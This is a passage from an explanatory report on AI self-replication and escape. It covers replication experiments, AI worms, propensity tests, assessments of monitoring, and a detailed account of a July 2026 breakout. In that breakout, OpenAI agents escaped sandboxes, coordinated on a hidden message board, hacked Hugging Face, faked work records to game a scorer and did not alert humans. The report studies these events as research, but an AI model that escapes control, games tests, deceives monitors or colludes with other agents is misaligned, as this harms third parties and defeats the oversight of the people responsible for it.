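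Air and colleagues recorded how far each run got. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it transferred the weights in only 8 and had a working copy at the end of 2. Opus 4.5 transferred the weights in 32 of 37 runs but rarely got them to work. Opus 4.6 usually did both. The rise from 6% to 81% therefore came almost entirely from models getting better at making a large model run on an unfamiliar machine, the stage at which the AI Security Institute had found models weak in 2025. Better hacking contributed almost nothing, because the targets were so easy that even the oldest Claude model took control of them every time.

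The records also show that many attempts succeeded at one stage but failed at the next. In the runs in which it didn't refuse, Qwen3.5-122B took control of the target 64% of the time but found the files it was meant to copy only 26% of the time.

Palisade then tested whether the copies could make copies. A copy on a machine that an agent had already taken over succeeded against a new target in 10 of 114 runs (9%). At the third machine, the copy succeeded in 6 of 94 runs (6%), again leaving out refusals. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. The researchers had rented all four machines and made three of them vulnerable, and they stopped the experiment at that point.

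These rates allow a rough estimate of R, the average number of successors per copy. If each copy had a single try with a 9% chance of success, R would be 0.09 and the population would die out almost at once. If a copy could keep trying, R would pass one after about a dozen tries, which might take six to twelve hours at 30 to 60 minutes per replication. But this assumes an endless supply of machines that are equally easy to break into and have the right chips. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they did not test this step.

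The targets were much weaker than most real ones. Each was a web application written by the researchers, with one easy flaw and none of the defensive layers that a company would normally add. It also stored login details where real applications rarely keep them, and the agent's instructions named the machine to attack. The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly told The Guardian that the researchers "are testing in environments that are like soft jelly in many cases", as quoted by Landymore in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. O'Reilly thought the study was probably the first in which a model had broken into a server and copied itself there, but expected the outcome to look far less scary in a company with even moderate monitoring.

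O'Reilly also objected that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would be very conspicuous. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, thought that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself because it needs so much hardware. Air and colleagues accept that large transfers are noticeable in principle, but reply that moving large models is routine for anyone who works with AI. O'Reilly and Watkins make the stronger case about frontier models, but it is less clear that they are right about small ones.

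### Smaller models on weaker machines

A month after Palisade's study, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* on a worm they had built around an open-weight model small enough to run on a single chip. They released it on an isolated network of 33 machines, which they had given weaknesses common in real companies. In 15 seven-day runs, it copied itself to an average of about 20 machines (62%), and the longest chain of copies reached seven generations. The average includes devices too weak to run a model, so not every copy held the weights.

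This worm worked out a new attack for each machine, whereas an ordinary worm carries a fixed list of weaknesses to exploit, and defenders can stop it by repairing those. It exploited three weaknesses that became public only in 2026, after its model's training had ended. The researchers withheld many details of its design and deliberately did nothing to help it hide.

Their worm is evidence of what criminals might build, but it doesn't show an AI escaping on its own initiative. It does affect how we should interpret the other tests. Earlier evaluations had found that models of this size couldn't replicate or do serious hacking. Guan and colleagues think the models could already reason well enough and mainly lacked specialist knowledge, which their software supplied. If they are right, a failed test may reflect the limits of the scaffold as much as those of the model.

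In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026), Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman consider whether a small model could spread across household devices such as smart ovens and cheap TV boxes. In their test, an agent built on a model with 9 billion weights got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Kovacs (2026), in *Small AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate on IoT Devices, Anthropic Warns*, highlighted the finding that cheap TV boxes can run capable models.

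In Zhou and Freeman's simplified tests, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could carry out the whole replication. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman calculate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and that small models able to replicate might follow soon after.

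Zhou and Freeman project that such a population would take days to double, which is fairly slow. At three days per doubling, one copy would become about a thousand in a month, whereas the WannaCry worm of 2017, which used no AI, hit hundreds of thousands of computers within days. The projection matters because hardware would not be an obstacle, since a great many ordinary devices could run a small model. The copies would not depend on any single data centre, but they would also be much less capable than a frontier model, and so less likely to do catastrophic harm.

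### Whether models try

In all of these experiments, the agents copied a model because someone had told them to. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a perfect score on RepliBench would not necessarily mean that a model would try to replicate itself spontaneously. To test whether an agent is inclined to copy itself, researchers have to create a situation in which copying would be useful and then see what the agent does.

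The best-known examples date from 2024. When the evaluation group Apollo Research told models they were about to be replaced, some tried to copy their weights to another server. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, then gave it a chance to take its weights elsewhere. According to a summary by Air and colleagues, it tried in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. These situations were all staged, and no weights were actually transferred. The low control rate suggests that the model had no general tendency to escape, but that certain threats could lead it to try.

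The AI Security Institute took these results seriously in April 2025 and thought that the main barrier to escape in the real world might be a lack of ability rather than a lack of motivation. By that December, it had seen models' ability rise steeply but had no evidence of them trying to replicate spontaneously. This is compatible with the results of the 2024 experiments, since the institute's tests did not threaten models as those experiments did.

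In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether agents doing realistic work would decide for themselves to make copies. They put each of 21 models in charge of an online service running on a cluster of computers. In one scenario, the service had too many requests and the agent had to bring the load back to a healthy level. In the other, an automatic process kept shutting down instances of the service, and the agent had to keep the service available. The instructions never mentioned replication. Each model had ten trials in each scenario, and the researchers counted how often it made more copies than the task required.

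| Model | Made surplus copies when the service was overloaded | Made surplus copies when something was shutting the service down |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the models have a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication under pressure. "Self-replication" here means starting more instances of a service inside a cluster that the agent had permission to manage. Engineers call this scaling, and ordinary software routinely does it automatically. The commercial models ran on their companies' servers throughout, so their weights did not move.

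In the second scenario, the researchers counted the task as complete only if the agent "escaped", meaning that it set up its service separately from the part of the cluster under threat. But they had told the agent to keep the service available despite the shutdowns. A human engineer with the same instructions might well do the same, and would probably also start a few spare copies if something kept removing them. The high rates for the Claude models are therefore weak evidence of any wish to survive and better evidence of carelessness with other people's computers, which could matter for a real agent too.

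The table also gives little evidence that each model has a fixed inclination to copy itself. Claude Sonnet 4 was among the most restrained models in the overloaded-service scenario, but copied itself more than any other model in the other scenario. Testing it only in the first would have suggested that it was safe.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the first scenario with an added rule that the agent must not use or interfere with the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini had made copies in nine trials out of ten without the rule, and made them in two with it. When the researchers also warned it that failure would mean being shut down and replaced, it made copies in three trials, including surplus copies in two, which it had not made under the rule alone. They describe this as a concerning tendency to disregard limits when self-preservation is at stake, although the number of trials with copies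 rose by only one. According to their figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only Claude model that obeyed the rule perfectly, although they write that the Claude models did so as a group. Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in every trial, with or without the threat.

In the Fudan group's second study, Pan and colleagues make a more striking claim about whether models try to copy themselves. They describe cases in which an agent working on an unrelated task learned that people intended to shut it down and copied itself elsewhere without being told to. Like the 2024 experiments, this shows that a model can resort to copying itself when a test presents it with a threat, but it provides little evidence of how often that would happen in ordinary use.

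Newer models are more likely to refuse a direct request to copy themselves. In the Fudan trials of 2024, neither model refused in twenty attempts. In Palisade's experiments, GPT-5 refused 6% of the time, GPT-5.1 33% and GPT-5.4 56%. Claude Opus 4 never refused, and Opus 4.6 refused in 10% of runs. The Qwen models refused often but inconsistently, and describing the task differently could change their answer. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can also train the refusals out of it. A model that refuses a suspicious request might still copy itself if it had its own reason to leave.

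### What the tests can miss

All of these tests are simpler than the real world. The simulated companies have no fraud departments, and the practice targets have no security staff. The end-to-end experiments were also short. The Fudan and Palisade agents ran for minutes or hours and the Toronto worm for a week, and none of them had to earn the money for its hardware. Whether agents could survive long-term, the source of much of METR's doubt about rogue replication, is still largely untested.

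Tests can also make a model look less capable than it is, either because the scaffolding limits it or because it is unwilling to do the task. Better scaffolds raised the performance of small models in Guan and colleagues' experiments, and Air and colleagues did not tune their scaffolding for any particular model. During the RepliBench tests, some models claimed to have finished a task without having done anything, and some quietly skipped the parts that seemed unethical.

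The hardest problem is that a model may recognise the test. The AI Security Institute saw models notice that they were in a simulation and refuse to continue. Such refusals are easy to spot, but a model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The institute confirmed that models told to sandbag can do so subtly enough to fool automated monitors.

The institute used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of its past tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming without being prompted to. It found no model reasoning about doing so, but in a few cases a model noticed that it was being evaluated and acted differently. The monitor could only read what the models had written down, and the institute expects this method to become less reliable as models learn to do more of their work without writing out the steps. The problem is worse when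 testing whether models try to escape than when testing whether they can, because a model that behaved well only when it suspected a test would leave the same record as one with no inclination to escape.

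## What outside assessors found at AI companies

Anyone could buy or download most of the models in those tests. An agent with a real chance of escaping, or of hiding inside an AI company, would more likely run on a newer model that only the company's staff can use. Outsiders can study such a model only if the company lets them, and METR has done so at several of the largest developers. In late 2025 it could still argue that models were too weak to survive on their own. Its later assessments are also fairly reassuring, but the arguments behind them are weaker.

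### A ceiling of twenty hours

In its argument about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR forecast whether OpenAI could build, within six months, a model able to get and defend the resources it would need to run independently.

METR first gave the model 170 tasks, mostly in software, for which it knew or had estimated how long a skilled person takes. It then fitted a curve to show how the model's success rate fell as the tasks got longer. On that curve, the model succeeds 50% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and 80% of the time at tasks that take about half an hour.

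METR then projected the 50% figure forward to April 2026, based on the pace of OpenAI's earlier models. To be deliberately pessimistic, it allowed for OpenAI having already had an equally good model in-house for two months, and it chose a growth path steeper than all but 2.5% of those it simulated. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes. A horizon that doubled every four months, with the same two-month head start, would have reached about nine hours. METR thought most other projection methods would give results under 20 hours, so it used 20 hours as its ceiling.

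The rest of the argument relied on judgment. An agent with a 20-hour horizon would fail at least half the time at software tasks longer than that. One of METR's examples of such a task was setting up a language model service that keeps working when hardware fails, which is close to what an escaped model would have to do. METR expected agents to succeed 80% of the time only on tasks up to about a quarter as long as their 50% horizon, so they would also fail more than a fifth of the time at day-long tasks. An escaped agent would need to be far more reliable than that, and METR had found that agents do worse in messy real situations than on its tests.

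METR also checked whether it had underestimated the model. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes, and also counting as successes the runs in which the model had cheated raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes. On other points, METR relied on assurances from OpenAI, which it did not verify. For example, OpenAI said that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning.

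### Whether the ceiling still holds

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. METR's projection covered only OpenAI's models, but this Anthropic model nearly reached the projection's worst case two months early. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, but by early March she thought that was much too conservative. She doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, since its confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the best models now succeed at nearly all the tasks, and the few that remain can't distinguish between models.

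In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which meant the tests could not check the upper limit they were needed for.

Models' time horizon on well-specified software tasks has nonetheless almost certainly passed 20 hours. It was 12 hours in February. If it kept doubling every seven months, the long-run pace, it would have reached 20 hours in July and about 32 by December. If it doubled every four months, the more recent pace, it would have passed 20 hours in May and reached about 68 by December. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also provides direct evidence, describing agents that could already recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, in tests that would take people weeks.

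METR argued only that a model below 20 hours almost certainly couldn't replicate, so losing that ceiling removes a reason for confidence without showing that any model can. The remaining argument rests on the gap between tidy tests and the real world, and the newer evidence on that gap is mixed. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

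Neither task has much to do with escaping, but the results suggest that success on software projects with a clear right answer is a poor predictor of success at work that depends on judgment. An escaped agent would have to make many judgment calls, such as whom to trust or when to move.

The time horizon is also less precise than it looks. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous blog post by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the variation between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours could then be 5 or 28 hours. The doubling time hardly changed in any version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

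Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all about equally hard for an AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecast based partly on the years when models were making the easier increase would tend to predict progress that is too fast, which makes it more striking that Opus 4.6 came so close to METR's worst case.

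GPT-5's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds about half the time, was 2 hours 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied between tasks of similar length. On tasks of roughly two hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An agent trying to escape can get past an obstacle of the mixed kind by trying again, but retrying won't help if even one necessary step is of the kind it always fails.

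### Inside four companies

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning, and told it how staff used and monitored AI agents. METR assessed everything each company was running at the time, whereas most safety assessments cover one model at its release. The broader approach makes more sense for rogue deployments, because an agent could start one months before the public hears of its model.

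METR organised the evidence as a detective might, asking whether the agents had the means, the motive and the opportunity.

In software work where progress is easy to check, agents finished projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do, the abilities that a hidden group of agents would need most. METR based this assessment partly on eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems.

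To assess motive, METR collected incidents of agents misbehaving and charted each by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much it had done to avoid detection. The incidents came from published reports, private disclosures by the companies, and cheating on METR's own tests. METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain lasting power.

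METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations, so these incidents are a different kind of evidence from the laboratory experiments in which researchers threatened a model with replacement. They suggest that an agent might start a small rogue deployment because extra copies could help with a difficult task. But we can't infer how common such behaviour is from incidents gathered wherever people had noticed them. The companies' agents do an enormous amount of work, and METR had no complete record of what had gone wrong in it.

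An AI's opportunity to misbehave depended on whether anyone would notice. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many cases of bad behaviour, but their quality varied. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes. The best models of the time had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so METR thought they would find it very hard to evade monitors that could read it. This safeguard would weaken if later models could solve such problems without writing out their reasoning.

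METR thought only small rogue deployments were plausible. Agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. Both limits assume the company already suspects something. Agents that give no cause for suspicion face only routine monitoring, which METR's researcher had beaten.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. The breakout at OpenAI came first, in July, four months after the assessment ended.

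### The reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes its own assessments of how dangerous its models are, and METR has reviewed several of them. In its first review, in October 2025, METR (2025) agreed that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a low risk of catastrophic sabotage. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would miss. It thought this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 would not cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. It again agreed with the conclusion, but not solely because of Anthropic's evidence.

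On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published the review most relevant to escape, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which examined Anthropic's assessment of its models as of July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk is low, partly because the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. It also argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, given how Anthropic trained the models and what its tests found, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did try something.

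Anthropic itself had raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". It cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests but said its arguments would probably still support "very low", as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company also had one of its models, Mythos 5, review the assessment, with access to internal messages and code.

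The METR reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put much less trust in the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

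A finding of low risk won't hold for long if it depends on a model's limited ability. Good safeguards and good alignment training might still work on next year's model, but AI companies are spending enormous sums to make their models more capable. What happened to the 20-hour ceiling suggests how quickly limited ability can stop being a protection.

METR published two more assessments on 5 November, both about how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on the same work, for which Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk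 report and extensive other non-public data. According to Newsroom America, METR found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

In 2025, METR's warning sign was AI that makes researchers more than ten times faster. That isn't directly comparable to a doubling in the pace of progress, because researchers could work ten times faster without progress speeding up tenfold if they still had to wait for chips to run their experiments. Even so, a doubling would mean that agents already do a large part of the research, and Cotra thinks a hidden group would be hardest to find in that setting.

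### Access on the companies' terms

These assessments draw on information that no outside laboratory could get. The companies chose which information to share and, to varying degrees, what METR could publish about it.

| Assessment | What METR could examine | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | The model, some of its written reasoning, and OpenAI's assurances | OpenAI had to review and approve the text |
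| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Internal models with their raw reasoning, and non-public information from four companies | Companies could withdraw silently or redact their own information, but had no right to approve the report |
| Misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | Only the internal version of Anthropic's own report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review; it redacted nothing |
| AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

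The two reviews from autumn 2026 show a trade-off between how much an assessor sees and how much it can publish. Anthropic cut nothing from the October review, but METR had seen little beyond the company's own account. METR saw far more for the November review but could tell the public much less of it. It was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check most of the reasons for them. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could help its competitors, which is believable, since details of how a company speeds up its research would be valuable to them.

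METR is open about these limits. It wrote that OpenAI's review of its assessment was meant to protect confidential information and changed none of its conclusions, but that the public should not rely on such an arrangement as robust oversight. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR said it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and had avoided comparing companies, partly to preserve its working relationships. Companies could also withdraw silently, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part alongside the four that stayed to the end, then left when it saw where the findings were heading.

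In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give evaluators such as METR permanent, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Gyges (2026) responded in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check, and that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside from an audit. AI companies have also given METR access to their models and credit to use them.

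If these ties affect METR's findings, they should mostly make the findings milder. Unwelcome findings, such as that one researcher could fool the monitors, are therefore easier to believe than METR's reassurances, which depend more on what the companies chose to show. METR may also be somewhat biased toward overstating the dangers, because it exists to study catastrophic risks from AI and its staff take them seriously.

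Better terms would solve only part of the problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent". Companies report how their models score on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Even an assessor with full access to the company would have this difficulty.

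## The July 2026 breakout from OpenAI's test environment

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack rather than whether they behaved well. During the tests, agents left their sandboxes, reached the internet and spent two days inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI took another week to work out that its own models were responsible.

Two long accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report covering April to July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why, mostly in the week of the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

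### Notes on a shared server

The agents first got around their limits during training, on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet to complete from documents on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, which unintentionally made the task impossible. It could reach little besides Artifactory, a server from which OpenAI's agents downloaded software packages. It tried to get online through Artifactory and failed, but left a file there. Four days later, another agent, which was missing a protein database file, left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

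Other agents began finding such notes on 13 May and adding their own. OpenAI had given them all the same login, so they could exchange messages without breaking into anything. By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, with help from other agents' notes. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent both exchanging messages and using the flaw to reach the internet.

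On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the server. A security monitor raised an alert the next day. The staff on call traced the alert to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages and move around the network. They advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

The agents then overloaded the server, which went down late on 4 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI investigated the outage and found that agents had compromised the server. Staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a new server running by 6 July. Replacing the server also erased the messages. The leaders in charge of the response didn't know about the message board, although the staff on call had seen it nine days before. OpenAI restarted its hacking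 tests on 7 July.

The clean-up closed the holes that staff had found, but the model behind most of the later activity had already trained while agents were leaving each other messages and getting online. OpenAI found that training had reinforced this behaviour. Just after midnight on 8 July (all times here are UTC), agents reached the internet again through a flaw nobody had known about.

### Two days inside Hugging Face

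Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help on the new server. Within three hours, 53 agents had sent more than a thousand messages. The next morning, an agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget took over the first agent's notes and began assigning work to others. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this second agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active.

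On 10 July, an agent found and shared 14 working Hugging Face logins that their owners had left exposed on the internet. Early on 11 July, agents got a Hugging Face server to reveal internal information, and by that afternoon they were running their own commands on one. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. By the end, they had run commands on 41 servers, downloaded four private collections of source code and obtained credentials for databases, the company's private network and its internal messaging system.

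Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. A large share of them, including all of the attack's main coordinators, had already stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues don't know why.

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent system was responsible but not whose system it was. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The company's statement, quoted by Ingram in *Should we be worried about the Hugging Face hack?*, described unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reported that the company found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets. A tampered model could have spread to everyone who downloaded it.

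OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. Meanwhile, agents at OpenAI had resumed attacking OpenAI's own network. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys that the earlier agents had left on the server and used them to regain administrator access. A security alert went off at 12:03. At 14:43, agents were reading 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. OpenAI's security team caught these agents, but the agents had gained much of their access in the five and a half hours after the alert.

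The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion, which connected the two cases. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, about ten days after the attack began. Tom's Hardware highlighted the delay in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. In that first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. However, the alert was about the attack on OpenAI's network, and it came six days after Hugging Face had ended the attack on its own network.

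### Cheating a scorer that was not there

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them used the message board, sending at least 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests.

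In ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Within hours of finding each other, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the research paper about the test and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they got the flag and fail them for cheating. They spent most of the following days trying to make the cheat look like a legitimate solution.

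The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Wijk and colleagues used AI to analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 hoped to learn about the scorer or access it, and 89 hoped to find solutions or records of earlier attempts. Many had both motives, but the scorer was the main one for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check this analysis carefully and found the two motives hard to tell apart. OpenAI first said that the models broke in to get test solutions. On either account, the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and neither OpenAI nor the investigators found that they were trying to get free.

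The scorer that the agents expected did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only whether the flag was correct, so the agents could have submitted it on the first night and received full marks.

The narrow motive is only partly reassuring, because 66 of the 100 agents in the same sample also showed a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure, and others spoke of gaining abilities useful to the group. This is the clearest real case so far of premise 1 in the argument for catastrophe, though none of these agents is known to have wanted to keep the extra machines after the test.

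The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records that the investigators read contained faked entries. All the fakes they noticed were small, obvious trials, and the agents' reasoning behind them was about fooling the scorer. More skilful fakes would have been harder to spot.

### Agents that declined

Some agents refused to join in. One looked at what others were doing to Hugging Face and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Another recognised "infrastructure hacking" and decided against it. OpenAI says such agents "walked away", and that a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

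Neither OpenAI nor the investigators counted the refusals, but they must have been rare. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. At most about fifty did not, and some of those may have been busy with other work.

Far more often, agents noticed that the attack was wrong or outside their task and carried on. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another held off running unauthorised code at Hugging Face, then ran it after a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Pressure from other agents could also restrain an agent. When one asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the first complied. Both were probably involved in the hacking. None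 of the agents that objected alerted a human.

### How far up the ladder the agents got

Of the six rungs between a breakout and long-term survival, the agents clearly reached only the lowest.

| Rung | What happened |
|---|---|
| Breakout | Agents reached the internet in May, and again in July after the clean-up |
| Self-exfiltration | No known case, but neither OpenAI nor the investigators say whether any weights were copied |
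| Running elsewhere | Agents ran commands on outside computers; no known case of a model running there |
| Paying for itself | No; OpenAI paid for the computing, and agents used free services and other people's accounts |
| Making copies | No known case; OpenAI started the agents, which passed on notes to later ones |
| Surviving removal | The message board came back after the clean-up, but OpenAI could stop the agents by ending the tests |

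OpenAI's technical report doesn't address whether agents reached or copied any model's weights. It describes how OpenAI locked down the weights of the internal research models by 23 July, then found and shut down one more version on 29 July. Wijk and colleagues don't address the weights either, because they had agreed with OpenAI to leave out the extent of the break-in. Neither account says outright that no model ran outside OpenAI.

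*…but have the weights left the server?*, an essay written after the incident, urged people to demand proof from OpenAI that no copy was running elsewhere, though it granted that this didn't seem "all that likely". What we know of the agents' motives supports that view, because a copy of the model on another computer would not have raised their test scores. None of the large projects that Wijk and colleagues describe involved copying a model. But their records end on 13 July, and agents gained their deepest access to OpenAI's own systems six days later. OpenAI could settle much of this by saying whether the agents could reach any weights from those systems.

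The agents controlled a sandbox outside OpenAI, which a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud computing company. They used it together with the Hugging Face servers to run commands and move files. As far as either account shows, the model itself stayed on OpenAI's machines throughout, which is why ending the tests was enough to stop the agents.

The handover between agents somewhat resembles self-replication without copying the weights. An agent near the end of its budget gave its notes to another agent with the same task and the same kind of model, which continued the work. But OpenAI had started both agents, so neither had reproduced. It is also a stretch to call the incident a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because OpenAI knew that the agents were running, even though it didn't know what they were doing. After the July alert, responders removed 22 administrator accounts and six sets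 of running programs that agents had created on OpenAI's systems. OpenAI doesn't describe any of those programs as running a model.

### The causes OpenAI names

OpenAI found that it had rewarded its models for cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed the records of a training run that contributed to the internal model and found that this kind of cheating had become more common as training went on.

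Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to use what they had learned. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also trained the internal model to be highly persistent, and it gave some agents far more computing time than customers can buy. The longer the agents worked, the more likely they were to find the message board. They had little to gain from giving up, and OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping.

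The agents' communication with each other had a similar origin. OpenAI trains its models to work in teams through an official messaging tool, and it thinks they generalised from this to making their own channels.

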